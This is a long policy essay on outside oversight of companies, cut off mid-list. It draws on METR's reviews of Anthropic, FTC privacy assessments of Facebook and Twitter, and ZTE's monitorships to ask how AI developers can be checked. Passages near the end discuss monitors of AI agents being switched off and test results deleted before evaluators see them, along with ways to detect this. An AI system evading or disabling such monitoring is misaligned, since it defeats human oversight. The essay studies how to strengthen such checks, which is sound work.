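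Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. That was unusually frank, and a single company can't set up an industry-wide fund. But Anthropic could remove some of the pressure on evaluators now by, for example, committing an evaluator's fees several years ahead, giving up the right to end the contract over an unwelcome finding, and letting an outside body choose the next evaluator.

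### The case against METR as a check

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), the blogger SE Gyges answered with a flat no. The essay came out after Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks.

Gyges mainly objects that METR's staff are too close to the people they would be checking. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside.

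The essay also objects to METR's size, about 35 employees compared with thousands at Anthropic, and to its finances. METR turns down cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. These tokens can be worth millions of dollars. METR also has indirect ties to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient once funded the organization METR split off from, and it funded a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that RAND's money was meant for METR all along, but admits having no proof. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Finally, the essay objects that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

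METR's published reviews are the best reply, because some of them criticized Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July. Anthropic also had the right to veto a review published in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review reports that the company redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

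An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published the findings of May and November. But the November review also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, which was probably the conclusion Anthropic cared about most. Only a second team doing the same work with the same access could show whether reviewers with fewer ties would have been harsher, just as it took repeated measurements to expose the false readings in Gujarat.

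Publishing the evidence would be a partial substitute. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that if evaluators explain what they relied on, other scientists can tell which evaluators are overly friendly. This has already proved difficult. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors. METR was at least able to disclose that evidence had been redacted, so readers knew how much they were taking on trust.

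Gyges's objection about social ties is stronger than the one about the RAND grant. The grant is a much weaker tie than a direct fee, especially since funders who care about AI safety may welcome criticism of Anthropic. Random assignment can send a pollution auditor to an unfamiliar plant, but it wouldn't remove the social ties of METR's staff. There may also be few experts on frontier models without such ties, so excluding everyone who has them could exclude the people most able to spot a problem. METR could keep staff with close personal ties off the relevant reviews. It could also hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts publicly, as Gyges suggests.

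Whether METR has enough staff depends on what it is supposed to do. A few dozen people can check selected claims, as auditors do by sampling, but they can't follow everything in a company of thousands. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim that it was "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". Accenture can supply many more people, but it has more commercial ties.

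Anthropic's power to end the arrangement may be the most serious of the problems, though Gyges treats it as the least. In the Gujarat experiment, a plant could not dismiss the auditor assigned to it, however bad the report. Even if METR's staff are entirely honest, they may hesitate over a finding that could lead Anthropic to end their access, particularly if they think a more compliant evaluator would replace them.

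### Licensed verifiers and insurers

Several lawmakers want to adopt the kind of licensed private oversight that Gillian Hadfield has proposed. Licensed bodies called independent verification organizations would certify developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire these organizations, which would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot program with up to five of them, and their certification would help a company defend itself in court. A California bill would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed.

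Under these plans, developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a design flaw. Supporters expect competition to produce better technical standards, but verifiers could also compete by being easy to satisfy. The threat of losing their license should discourage that, but the same threat did little to deter Gujarat's auditors when hardly anyone checked their work. A licensing law would be stronger if the regulator assigned the verifiers and paid a second team to repeat some of their tests.

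The essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $1 billion in damage and puts the chance of a full claim at 1% a year. It needs a premium of at least $10 million a year to cover the claims it expects. If the true chance is 5%, it will pay out an average of $50 million a year, $40 million more than it expected, whereas a verifier that made the same mistake would keep its fee.

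Insurance works less well for the worst risks. An insurer can't lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one ten times larger. If serious accidents are rare, it could also collect premiums for years before discovering it had charged too little. It would care only about harm for which a court might hold the developer liable. The incentives are better for smaller, more frequent harms. The insurer would still need experts to test the models, but it could choose and pay them itself, and it would lose money if their reports were too lenient.

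## Periodic assessments: Facebook and Twitter

Even an outside assessor with no reason to please a company can miss serious problems if the company decides what gets checked. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has relied on this kind of assessment for years. Its privacy and security orders often require the company to hire an assessor, who usually reports every two years. Facebook and Twitter both agreed to such orders and later paid large penalties for breaching them.

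### How an assessment works

These orders set a broad duty and leave the details to the company. Facebook's 2012 order, for example, required a "comprehensive privacy program" that was "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks.

1. Facebook designed the program. It identified its privacy risks and wrote controls, meaning the policies and procedures that were supposed to reduce them. Facebook (2015) told the FTC that the program consisted of nine general assertions backed by 61 controls.
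2. Facebook's management stated in writing that the program was in place and working. This was an attestation.
3. The assessor tested the controls, for example by interviewing staff or inspecting samples of records.
4. The assessor certified whether the controls had worked well enough over the period, judged against the program that management had described.
5. Facebook sent the report to the FTC, which released a heavily redacted version.

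The fourth step is the weak point. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, argues that such assessments can be circular, because management asserts that its program is reasonable and the assessor certifies it based on that assertion. Gray quotes a security specialist who compared a similar certification to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar and the certifier confirms only that the company cleared it.

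Testing can be equally shallow. An assessor could say it had tested a company's password control after checking only that a policy requires strong passwords. A more demanding test would be to try setting a weak password and see whether the system refuses it.

The accounting profession had a detailed public checklist for privacy programs, but Google and Facebook wrote their own criteria. The orders allowed this because they required "procedures and standards generally accepted in the profession", and the profession recommended the checklist but did not require it. One of the seven points in Google's assessment was that the company had specific employees working on its privacy program.

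Gray had only redacted reports, so the assessors may have tested more than the public could see. Gray also thinks an assessment based on management's assertions could come close to a real audit if the controls were detailed enough. But the assessments fell short of what FTC officials had promised. David Vladeck, who headed the agency's consumer protection bureau, had said auditors would make sure Google and Facebook were actually meeting the commitments in their privacy policies.

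### Facebook's clean reports

In its 2012 complaint, the FTC charged that Facebook let users limit who could see their information, but still shared it with outside developers. The resulting order required Facebook to get users' consent for sharing that went materially beyond their privacy settings. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC as its assessor.

The same kind of sharing then led to the Cambridge Analytica affair. In 2014 an app began collecting data on its users and their Facebook friends, and the data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. It covered as many as 87 million people. Facebook learned of the problem in December 2015, yet PwC concluded in its assessment of the two years to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". The opinion, reproduced in Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy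 policies in 2017* (2018), based that conclusion on the program "set forth in Management's Assertion".

The Jersey Evening Post noted that the published report left unclear whether Facebook had told its assessor, PwC, about Cambridge Analytica. If Facebook had not, PwC was relying on the company to volunteer the most important fact of the period. If Facebook had, PwC must have decided that the controls were good enough anyway. A duty to tell the assessor about every serious incident would fix the first problem, but the second would need a stricter standard for passing.

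PwC reached a very different view in its next assessment. In June 2019 it told Facebook that it could not complete the work, but that it would have found the controls were not operating effectively enough, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. An assessor could evidently reach a negative conclusion under the 2012 order, but PwC did so only after the affair was public and the FTC was investigating.

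A month later the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty. The government alleged that Facebook had misled users about their control over their data and about what outside developers could see. It also alleged that Facebook had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy program, although PwC had certified the program two years earlier.

### A stronger assessor and a stalled case

The 2019 settlement, which took effect in April 2020, was meant to fix the assessments. The assessor now had to gather facts and test controls independently, and the findings could not "rely primarily on assertions or attestations by Facebook management" (FTC, 2019). The FTC could approve or remove the assessor. Facebook also had to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch, and report incidents that compromised the data of 500 or more users.

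Facebook selected the consulting firm Protiviti, and the FTC and the Justice Department approved the choice. Protiviti's first report, from July 2021, was more than 230 pages long and covered the program's first six months. Protiviti credited Facebook with laying the foundations of an effective program, but also listed gaps and weaknesses and concluded that "substantial additional work is required". Facebook (2021) presented the report to the FTC as confirmation that the order had been a "watershed moment". The FTC read it as evidence of substantial risks to the public, partly because some of the gaps concerned outside developers, the problem behind both earlier cases.

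Protiviti's report was far more useful to a regulator than PwC's clean opinion. The new rules for assessors probably helped, but other differences may have contributed. Protiviti was examining a program that Facebook had just rebuilt, so it was bound to find unfinished work, and it knew how PwC's reports had turned out.

In May 2023 the FTC used Protiviti's findings to propose tougher terms for Facebook, by then renamed Meta. The *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* would have stopped Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. It would also have barred Meta from releasing any new or changed product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps or weaknesses.

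That second term would have given an outside assessor a veto over launches, which no AI safety commitment has yet done. It might also have damaged the assessments, because a company with every launch at stake would press hard for a clean report. Karnofsky described similar pressure on Anthropic to declare its models harmless. An assessor with a veto would need strong protection from the company that hires it.

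Meta (2024) opposed the proposal, telling the FTC that it had "more than satisfied" every requirement for the privacy program. The American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, objected that the agency was relying on an outdated report, the first of a series. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but the FTC was responsible for the delay, since it had received the report 22 months before it acted.

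The case then became a dispute over who controls the settlement. Federal judge Timothy Kelly ruled in November 2023 that he had no jurisdiction to stop the FTC. An appeals court reversed that ruling in May 2025 and told him to consider Meta's arguments, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. On November 12, 2026, Meta's lawyer was still arguing before a federal judge in Washington that the court, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The 2020 order remains in force, but the tougher terms the FTC proposed have not taken effect more than five years after Protiviti's report.

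Other governments have moved faster. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for false public statements about its data privacy practices, including some made after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. An August 2026 state settlement with Meta on age checks and other safety features requires an independent auditor to publish summaries of its findings (Protiviti, 2026).

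### Twitter's assessor leaves

The first order against Twitter, in 2011, came after hackers broke into its internal systems more than once. It barred the company from misleading users about security and privacy for 20 years. It also required Twitter to run a security program and have an outsider assess it every other year for ten years.

For much of that time, from 2013 to 2019, Twitter let advertisers target people using phone numbers and email addresses that users had provided to secure their accounts. In May 2022 Twitter paid a $150 million penalty for breaching the 2011 order and accepted a new order, which added a stronger privacy program and runs until 2042.

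Three months later Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who had run Twitter's security until the company fired him that January, made much broader accusations in a whistleblower complaint. He alleged that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order and that thousands of employees had poorly controlled access to live systems and user data. Twitter called his account inaccurate and said it had fired him for poor performance.

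No court has tested most of these claims. If Zatko was right, either a decade of assessments had missed basic failures or the FTC had not acted on what the assessors reported. Zatko told a Senate committee that the agency was letting companies grade their own homework. Unlike an assessor who visits every two years, he had worked every day with the systems and the people running them.

Twitter hired Ernst & Young in July 2022 as the first assessor under the new order. Elon Musk bought the company that October and laid off much of its staff. Ernst & Young withdrew in late February 2023, according to The Federalist (2023). In July 2023 the company, now X Corp., asked a federal court in San Francisco to end or change the order and to block the FTC from questioning Musk under oath. It accused the agency of bias and of pressing Ernst & Young to find fault with the company's security practices.

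Judge Thomas Hixson refused both requests in November 2023. Insurance Journal reported that Hixson said he had no legal power to release X from the FTC's oversight because the order belonged to the agency. He based the ruling on the limits of the court's authority, so it did not establish whether the FTC had pressured the assessor.

X's accusation deserves attention even without proof, because if a regulator dictates an assessor's conclusions, the public learns no more from them than if the company had bought them. A simple protection would be to keep a record of all communication between the agency and the assessor, so that a court could later check such a claim.

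The government had good reasons to look closely at X. It told the court that nobody was responsible for about 37% of the company's privacy controls, according to *Elon Musk tries again to escape FTC audits of X data handling*. Many controls can remain documented after the people who operated them have left, and an assessor would notice only by asking who owns each one.

The FTC also told Congress in 2024 that Musk had directed employees to take actions that would have violated the order. The concern was that outsiders would get unrestricted access to company systems and data. Longtime security staff stepped in and added safeguards, according to the advertising watchdog Check My Ads, which argues for continued oversight. An assessor reporting months or years later could have recorded a breach but not prevented it.

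In May 2026, X petitioned the FTC itself to set the order aside or end it at the close of the year. According to the FTC (2026), X argues that the company the FTC imposed the order on no longer exists, that everyone responsible for the earlier failures has left, and that it has since built a world-class privacy program. MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026) reports that twelve states led by Iowa support the petition, while privacy groups and several senators oppose it. The FTC does not appear to have ruled, so the order still applies.

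### Scope, attestation and delay

Some of these failures began with the scope of the assessments. In June 2015 the FTC asked how far PwC's latest assessment covered each company Facebook had acquired. Facebook replied that the order limited the assessment to the practices of Facebook, Inc. PwC confirmed that it had left out affiliates that operated independently, although it had tested any Facebook controls they used. Facebook completed its purchase of WhatsApp during the assessment period, but redactions in the released letters hide which affiliates PwC left out.

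Twitter's misuse of phone numbers probably fell into a similar gap. Gray quotes FTC official Maneesha Mithal, who explained that a security audit covers unauthorized access to data, while a privacy audit also covers what authorized people do with it. Twitter's 2011 order centered on a security program. An assessor looking for ways hackers might get in could easily have overlooked the company's own advertising business.

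A regulator can fix gaps like these by writing better orders and enforcing them. In 2017 the FTC brought a case accusing Upromise, a college savings company, of submitting assessments that were too narrow in scope.

Reliance on attestation is harder to fix because it can hide failures within an assessment's scope. Facebook's treatment of outside developers was central to the 2012 order, yet PwC still gave the program a clean report. For example, a control requiring developers to accept Facebook's rules could work as designed even while a developer ignored those rules.

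Facebook told parents that children using Messenger Kids, its chat app for children under 13, could talk only to contacts the parents had approved. But when a child started a group chat on an Android device by selecting several contacts at once, the app did not check whether those contacts were approved to talk to each other. The FTC found that this error lasted from June 2018 to July 2019. A tester with a few dummy accounts might have found it in an afternoon, while an assessor could have read an accurate description of the approval rule without learning of it.

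A clean report can protect the company. When the FTC pursued the identity-protection firm LifeLock in 2015, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen argued that the agency should not fault data security that an outside assessor had approved.

The FTC's slowness did the most damage after 2020, when it had a better assessor but took nearly two years to act on the findings. The courts have since added more than three years of delay. Before 2018 the problem was more complicated. The privacy group EPIC points out in *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order* that the agency never charged Facebook with a violation between 2012 and 2018. But a 2015 letter from the FTC shows that its staff read the assessments and noticed a real gap. They accepted a written explanation, then asked about acquisitions again in 2017 and accepted another written explanation.

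The FTC could have demanded more, because the order required Facebook to keep the material behind each assessment and to answer the agency's inquiries within ten days. PwC, however, addressed its explanation to Facebook, which it called "our client", and left the company to forward it. The FTC did not propose a specific duty to protect data held by acquired businesses until 2023, almost eight years after its first letter. William Kovacic, a former commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do privacy oversight "on the cheap".

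### Reviewing an AI developer's risk report

Some AI developers now publish risk reports, in which they explain what harm their models could do and why they consider the risk acceptable. A reviewer who sees only the report is in much the same position as PwC was in 2017. The developer has chosen the threats, the models and the evidence, and the reviewer can judge only whether the conclusion follows from them.

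Suppose a developer reports that an automated monitor checks everything its AI agents do on its internal network. A reviewer could examine the monitor's published error rate, find the argument sound, and never learn that one research team had switched the monitor off to save time. An outsider can find weak arguments in such a report, as METR has in Anthropic's risk reports, but discovering an omission takes evidence that the developer did not select. The reviewer would need a list of every agent in use, including internal ones, and would need to be the one choosing which logs to inspect. The reviewer could also stage a harmless but forbidden action to see whether the monitor caught it.

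The White House accord's test of whether controls work "as intended" has the same weakness, because Facebook's controls may well have worked as Facebook intended. Facebook's assessors reported on two-year periods, and the FTC then took 22 months to act on Protiviti's first report. Such delays would be a bigger problem for AI, because a developer could replace its leading model several times before the regulator responded to a warning about the first one.

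## Monitors inside the company: ZTE

The assessors at Facebook and Twitter reported periodically on programs the companies had designed themselves. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, has had outside monitors working inside it since 2017, including two separate teams for more than three years. The US government could also cut ZTE off from the American parts it needed to operate. This is probably the toughest monitoring the United States has publicly imposed on a foreign technology company, and ZTE had already deceived its own lawyers and accountants.

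### Hiding the sales to Iran

Most of the details come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation and ZTE Kangxun Telecommunications Ltd*. The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, enforces US export controls, which restrict where American technology may go even after a foreign company buys it. ZTE admitted all 380 violations it was charged with, 283 of which concerned equipment for North Korea.

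In late 2010 ZTE signed contracts to build and service networks for two Iranian telecoms operators, using American routers, servers and software. It planned to buy these through Beijing 8 Star, a company that two ZTE employees had set up the year before. Beijing 8 Star looked independent, but ZTE staffed and controlled it. Because Beijing 8 Star had no credit or trading history, other companies would not deal with it. A ZTE subsidiary did the buying instead, and ZTE usually shipped the American goods itself. Staff packed them among non-American goods, kept ZTE's name off the packing lists and wrote "YL" in place of Iran.

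In September 2011, ZTE's chief executive and three other senior executives signed a report in which the legal department warned that the United States could blacklist ZTE and ban it from buying American products. ZTE kept selling to Iran and organized the work more carefully. The report assigned more than 70 named employees to committees and offered a reward of about $64,000 for completing projects.

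Journalists exposed the scheme, and Fortune (2017) traces Commerce's investigation to Reuters reports in 2012. ZTE suspended its shipments in May 2012 but resumed them by July 2014 through another Chinese company. From August 2014, its outside lawyers told US investigators that the shipments had ended in March 2012. The lawyers did not know this was false, but senior ZTE managers did and had approved the statements in advance.

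ZTE had also hired forensic accountants, who search a company's records for evidence of wrongdoing. In January 2016 the chief executive met four other executives, and one of them took on the task of hiding the new shipments from the accountants. A team of 13 employees deleted every reference to the shipments, and ZTE then gave the accountants a falsified database that listed no exports to Iran after 2012. Each team member signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of about $150,000 for breaking it, and an automatic process deleted the team's emails every day. ZTE knew that its lawyers would rely on the accountants' findings when briefing the government.

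The accountants needed records that ZTE could not edit, such as American suppliers' sales records or bank records of payments from Iran. Analyzing that database more carefully would probably not have helped them, because the evidence was no longer in it. An AI developer could similarly deceive an evaluator by deleting a dangerous test result from a log before handing it over. If the developer rents its computing power, the evaluator could compare the log with the cloud provider's bills, which would still include the computing time used for the deleted test.

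### The 2017 settlement

The Commerce Department restricted American sales to ZTE in March 2016, and the company began correcting its false statements the following month. A year later it pleaded guilty to conspiring to export unlawfully, obstructing justice and lying to investigators. It paid a total of $892 million to the Justice, Commerce and Treasury departments.

Commerce added a further $300 million penalty and a seven-year export ban, both suspended, and either could take effect if ZTE broke the agreement within seven years. The ban would forbid ZTE to buy or use American goods and software covered by the export rules, and forbid anyone else to supply them to ZTE or repair those it already had. Commerce could enforce the ban without seizing anything in China, because American suppliers would have to stop selling to ZTE. A similar sanction on an AI company would need something that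 a government could withhold just as effectively.

In return for the suspension, ZTE had to submit six audit reports, answer Commerce's questions truthfully, and make its export records accessible from the United States. It also had to let US officials check where its shipments ended up, although checks inside China depended on an understanding with the Chinese commerce ministry.

The *Plea Agreement* that ZTE and the U.S. Department of Justice submitted to the court called for a monitor to review the company's export controls three times in three years. The monitor could inspect documents and facilities, interview staff and test computer systems. If the monitor found evidence of an unreported violation, it would normally inform ZTE's general counsel. If ZTE did not then tell the Justice Department within 14 business days, the monitor had to do so. The monitor could also report directly to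 the department without informing the company first.

ZTE could try to withhold material from the monitor that it considered legally privileged or a Chinese state secret, and a monitor who disagreed could only refer the dispute to the Justice Department. The monitor would learn about past violations but was not supposed to investigate them independently. This restriction makes sense when prosecutors have already finished an investigation, but it is riskier when the company lied throughout that investigation.

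Monahan, Snyder and colleagues (2017) report in *ZTE Update* that Judge Ed Kinkeade, who had to approve the plea, rejected the monitor ZTE and the prosecutors had agreed on. He chose James Stanton, a former Texas state judge, and made him report to the court. The court would also write Stanton's work plan and settle any disputes.

A monitor appointed by a judge has less reason to please the company or the prosecutors. But Stanton had no experience with US export controls, and Kinkeade described himself as Stanton's mentor, according to Reuters reporting summarized in iTnews Asia's *Reuters, Dow Jones move to unseal ZTE case records*. Members of Congress had complained about a similar personal tie when Chris Christie gave a monitorship to his former boss, John Ashcroft.

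### Who caught the false letters

ZTE soon lied again, this time about disciplining employees involved in the violations. In November 2016, while the first investigation was still open, its outside lawyers sent the government a letter describing how the company was disciplining them. A second letter, in July 2017, reported that ZTE had disciplined nine named people, three of whom had belonged to the team that destroyed evidence. Together, the letters covered 39 employees and officials.

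Commerce checked the letters by asking ZTE on February 2, 2018, for the current job, responsibilities, pay and bonuses of everyone named in them. On March 6, ZTE's lawyers admitted on a call that the letters contained false statements. ZTE had not issued the reprimands described in the letters until about a month after Commerce's request, and it had paid 2016 bonuses to all but one of the employees concerned. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* attributes the admission to the agency's own inquiries, and the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) likewise said that ZTE came forward only after the Bureau had asked for documents proving the discipline.

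The public evidence indicates that a government information request exposed ZTE's lie, and none of it shows that the monitor helped. Kinkeade had chosen Stanton about four months before ZTE sent the second letter, so having a monitor did not prevent the lie. Stanton may not have been looking at staff discipline, or he may have been too new to know whom to ask. Something in one of his sealed reports may also have prompted Commerce's request, but the Bureau does not mention this.

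The request worked because it was for facts that payroll records could confirm. The letters were attestations that ZTE could make without changing anyone's pay. The plea agreement had been stricter about four employees who signed a key document in the scheme. ZTE had to remove them within six months and prove it with documents. The government could have required the same proof for everyone else with very little effort.

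ZTE asked Commerce for leniency and for time to investigate what had gone wrong. It argued, plausibly, that it would not have risked a $300 million penalty and a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending reprimands and cutting bonuses. The Bureau refused, saying that ZTE had already taken irrational risks during the first investigation and that no explanation would make the letters true.

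ZTE's question exposes a weakness in suspended sanctions. A threat to the whole company may have little effect on a manager who wants to protect a few colleagues and does not expect anyone to check. Alternatively, ZTE may simply have failed to carry out its own instructions. In either case, asking for the payroll records earlier would have helped more than a larger suspended penalty.

Burns (2018), a lawyer who writes about export controls, argued that Commerce had no right to activate the ban because the conditions for suspending it covered matters such as audits, training and record-keeping, not disciplining staff or telling the truth about that discipline. But the settlement also required ZTE not to violate the export regulations again, and those regulations prohibit false statements to the Bureau. Commerce therefore seems to have had the better argument. It could have avoided the dispute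 by explicitly listing truthful statements among the conditions for suspending the ban.

### The ban and President Trump's reversal

Commerce activated the full seven-year ban on April 15, 2018. It could have collected the suspended $300 million instead, but the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that this was unlikely to make ZTE honest when $892 million had not.

ZTE lost its supply of American chips, software and components and had to halt its major operations, according to Reuters. Less than a month later, President Trump announced that he had told Commerce to help the company. "Too many jobs in China lost", he wrote in a tweet that Radical Compliance's *FAQs on ZTE's Compliance Settlement* reproduces. He also cited the harm to ZTE's American suppliers, according to IR Global's *Export Ban on Chinese Company to be Lifted in Light of Fine*. He was negotiating a trade deal with China,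 and Beijing had raised the ban in the talks.

The ban lasted 89 days. It was severe enough to force ZTE back to negotiations, but it also hurt American businesses and gave China something to bargain for. Political waivers can weaken any agreement, and they are especially likely when a sanction threatens to destroy a large company. ZTE's managers could reasonably conclude that a future president might rescue them again, though they could hardly count on it.

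### Escrow and a second chance

In June 2018 ZTE accepted much harsher terms. It paid another $1 billion and placed $400 million in escrow, where a bank would hold it until ZTE met its obligations or forfeited the money. ZTE also had to replace its entire board and senior leadership. Commerce imposed a new ten-year ban but suspended it, and can activate it at any time during a ten-year probation.

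Because the escrow money sits in an American bank, Commerce can take it without having to collect from a company in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) confirms that Commerce can also take only part of it, whereas under the 2017 order a breach made the whole $300 million payable. Partial forfeiture lets a regulator take, for example, $20 million for a late audit report, which is a stronger penalty than a warning letter but does not stop the company's production.

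Still, the escrow alone probably does not deter ZTE much. Its $400 million is only about a fifth of the almost $1.9 billion ZTE had paid by the time Commerce lifted the ban. If Commerce was right that $300 million more would not have reformed ZTE in April, the escrow alone was unlikely to do so in June. It is mainly useful for punishing breaches too small to justify a ban.

### Two monitors

The new agreement also required a "special compliance coordinator", in effect a second monitor. Commerce chose Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor.

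| | Court monitor: James Stanton | Coordinator: Roscoe Howard |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose him | Judge Kinkeade | Commerce |
| Whom he reports to | The court | Commerce, and ZTE's chief executive and board |
| Term | Three years from March 2017, later extended to five | Ten years, to 2028 |
| Main subject | ZTE's export controls and its compliance with the plea | Export compliance at ZTE and its affiliates worldwide |
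| Resources | ZTE paid bills that sometimes reached millions of dollars a month | ZTE pays for a staff of at least six |
| Possible consequences of a bad report | Longer probation or a new prosecution | Loss of the escrow money, or a ten-year ban |

Howard's team looked better suited to the job. VOA reported that the team had to include at least one expert in export controls, and the U.S. Department of Commerce promised it "unprecedented access across the company". The team also answers directly to the agency that can activate the ban.

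But Howard's role is both to coordinate ZTE's compliance and to monitor it, and he reports to both the chief executive and Commerce. He can probably get problems fixed faster as a result. Like some CFIUS monitors, though, he could end up judging controls he helped set up.

In October 2018 Kinkeade ruled that ZTE had violated its probation (Tomás, 2018, *US judge says ZTE violated the terms of a previous probation*). He extended Stanton's term by two years, to March 22, 2022. He also expanded Stanton's powers to match Howard's, according to a ZTE filing cited in Caixin's *U.S. Court Extends ZTE Compliance Monitor's Term to 2022* (2018). So for his first year and a half, the court's monitor had weaker powers than Commerce considered necessary.

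Two teams with similar powers could have checked each other's findings. For example, if both had independently examined the same sales records, Commerce could have compared the results, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. Torres Trade Law's *ZTE's Court-Appointed Monitorship Comes to a Close* describes the teams as independent but overlapping. It does not report whether anyone compared their findings, so ZTE may just have been paying two teams to do the same work.

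### The end of probation

Kinkeade held a hearing on March 14, 2022, about a week before probation was due to end. The government had accused a former ZTE research director of visa fraud, and Kinkeade had to decide whether the company had therefore violated its probation again. Torres Trade Law reports that he decided it had not. He let probation end on March 22 but encouraged the government to bring any reasonable charges against ZTE, especially for export violations.

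Stanton's monitorship ended with it, but Howard's continued. ZTE (2026) told its employees in March 2026 that Howard was still conducting audits, including unannounced visits in person or remotely. In the same statement, ZTE praised its own "significant advancements in export compliance", but it was under a suspended ban and had reason to want Commerce to hear this.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that ZTE might pay more than $1 billion to settle a Justice Department investigation into alleged bribes for telecoms contracts in South America and elsewhere. Caixin's *ZTE Faces Renewed U.S. Scrutiny Over Alleged Venezuela Bribery* (2025) reports that ZTE confirmed it was in talks with the department and said it opposed all corruption. One of Reuters's sources said that Commerce was also examining whether ZTE had violated the 2018 agreement. If Commerce finds a violation, it could take the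 escrow money and restore the ban, which would again cut ZTE off from suppliers such as Qualcomm, whose chips ZTE uses in its high-end phones.

According to one source in the Reuters report, the most recent act connected with the bribery took place in 2018, when Stanton was already at work. But the reviews laid out in the plea agreement dealt with export controls, so he could have done them well without examining how ZTE won its contracts. The plea did prohibit ZTE from committing any federal felony during probation, but that covered far more than anyone had a clear duty to check.

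The prosecutors had reason to consider bribery when they negotiated the plea, because in 2015 Norway's government pension fund had linked ZTE to corruption allegations in 18 countries. ZTE would have paid the extra cost of a monitor with expertise in both exports and bribery.

### What the monitors changed

The ban had the clearest effect. Less than eight weeks after Commerce activated it, ZTE had agreed to pay another $1 billion, replace its leaders and admit a second monitor for ten years. The public evidence from Stanton's first year shows nothing comparable. But outsiders are much less likely to notice a monitor's successes. If an employee dropped a plan to ship chips to Iran because Stanton's team might see the order, no one would announce it.

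The threat of a ban was far less effective than the ban itself. ZTE had been under a suspended ban for four months when it sent its false letter of July 2017, and it admitted the letter was false only after Commerce asked for pay records. A monitor could have exposed the lie, but an agency employee apparently did so for much less money by asking well-chosen questions.

Torres Trade Law concludes from the case that monitorships "do, in fact, improve corporate behavior". ZTE may well have improved, since Commerce had not reactivated the ban by the time of the Reuters report in December 2025, more than seven years after lifting it. But in 2018 alone ZTE nearly went out of business and got a new board, new senior managers and a second monitor. It is impossible to separate the monitors' effect from the effects of these other events without a similar company that went through the ban and had no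 monitors.

An agreement about Stanton's work required him to file every report under seal and the court to hold its proceedings in private. The public therefore cannot tell whether he discovered new violations, whether ZTE withheld documents as state secrets, or which of his recommendations it rejected. The plea agreement reasonably justifies some secrecy on the grounds that companies may cooperate less if their disclosures become public. That seems a weaker reason to seal Stanton's bills or the papers about his appointment.

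In June 2022 Reuters and Dow Jones asked the court to unseal the records. Both ZTE and the prosecutors indicated that they opposed the request, according to iTnews Asia. *United States v. ZTE Corporation*, a case page from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, whose lawyers represented the news organizations, lists the motion and the supporting brief but no ruling.

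## Checking the technology itself: TikTok, Huawei and Microsoft

ZTE fooled its accountants by editing its records before handing them over. Inspectors can reduce that risk by examining the product itself: its source code, the finished program, and the data going in and out. TikTok, Huawei and Microsoft have all let outsiders do this, and the inspectors at Huawei and Microsoft found real faults. But while people can read the source code that programmers write, they can barely read the machine instructions that a compiler turns it into for phones and servers to run. Inspectors therefore need build equivalence, meaning that the program that runs was built from the code they read.

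### How Project Texas was supposed to work

The US government feared that China's government could force ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to hand over data on the app's roughly 170 million American users, or could secretly influence which videos they saw. CFIUS began asking questions in 2019 about ByteDance's purchase of an earlier app, Musical.ly. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell. TikTok then spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating a national security agreement that would let ByteDance keep the app.

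TikTok called its plan Project Texas. Perault and Sacks (2023) described it in *Project Texas* after attending a company briefing, and a later court ruling adds details from the final draft of August 2022. The plan had six main parts.

1. A separate company. TikTok U.S. Data Security, or USDS, would employ everyone who handled American users' data, had access to the software or moderated content. CFIUS would review its directors and could block individual hires.
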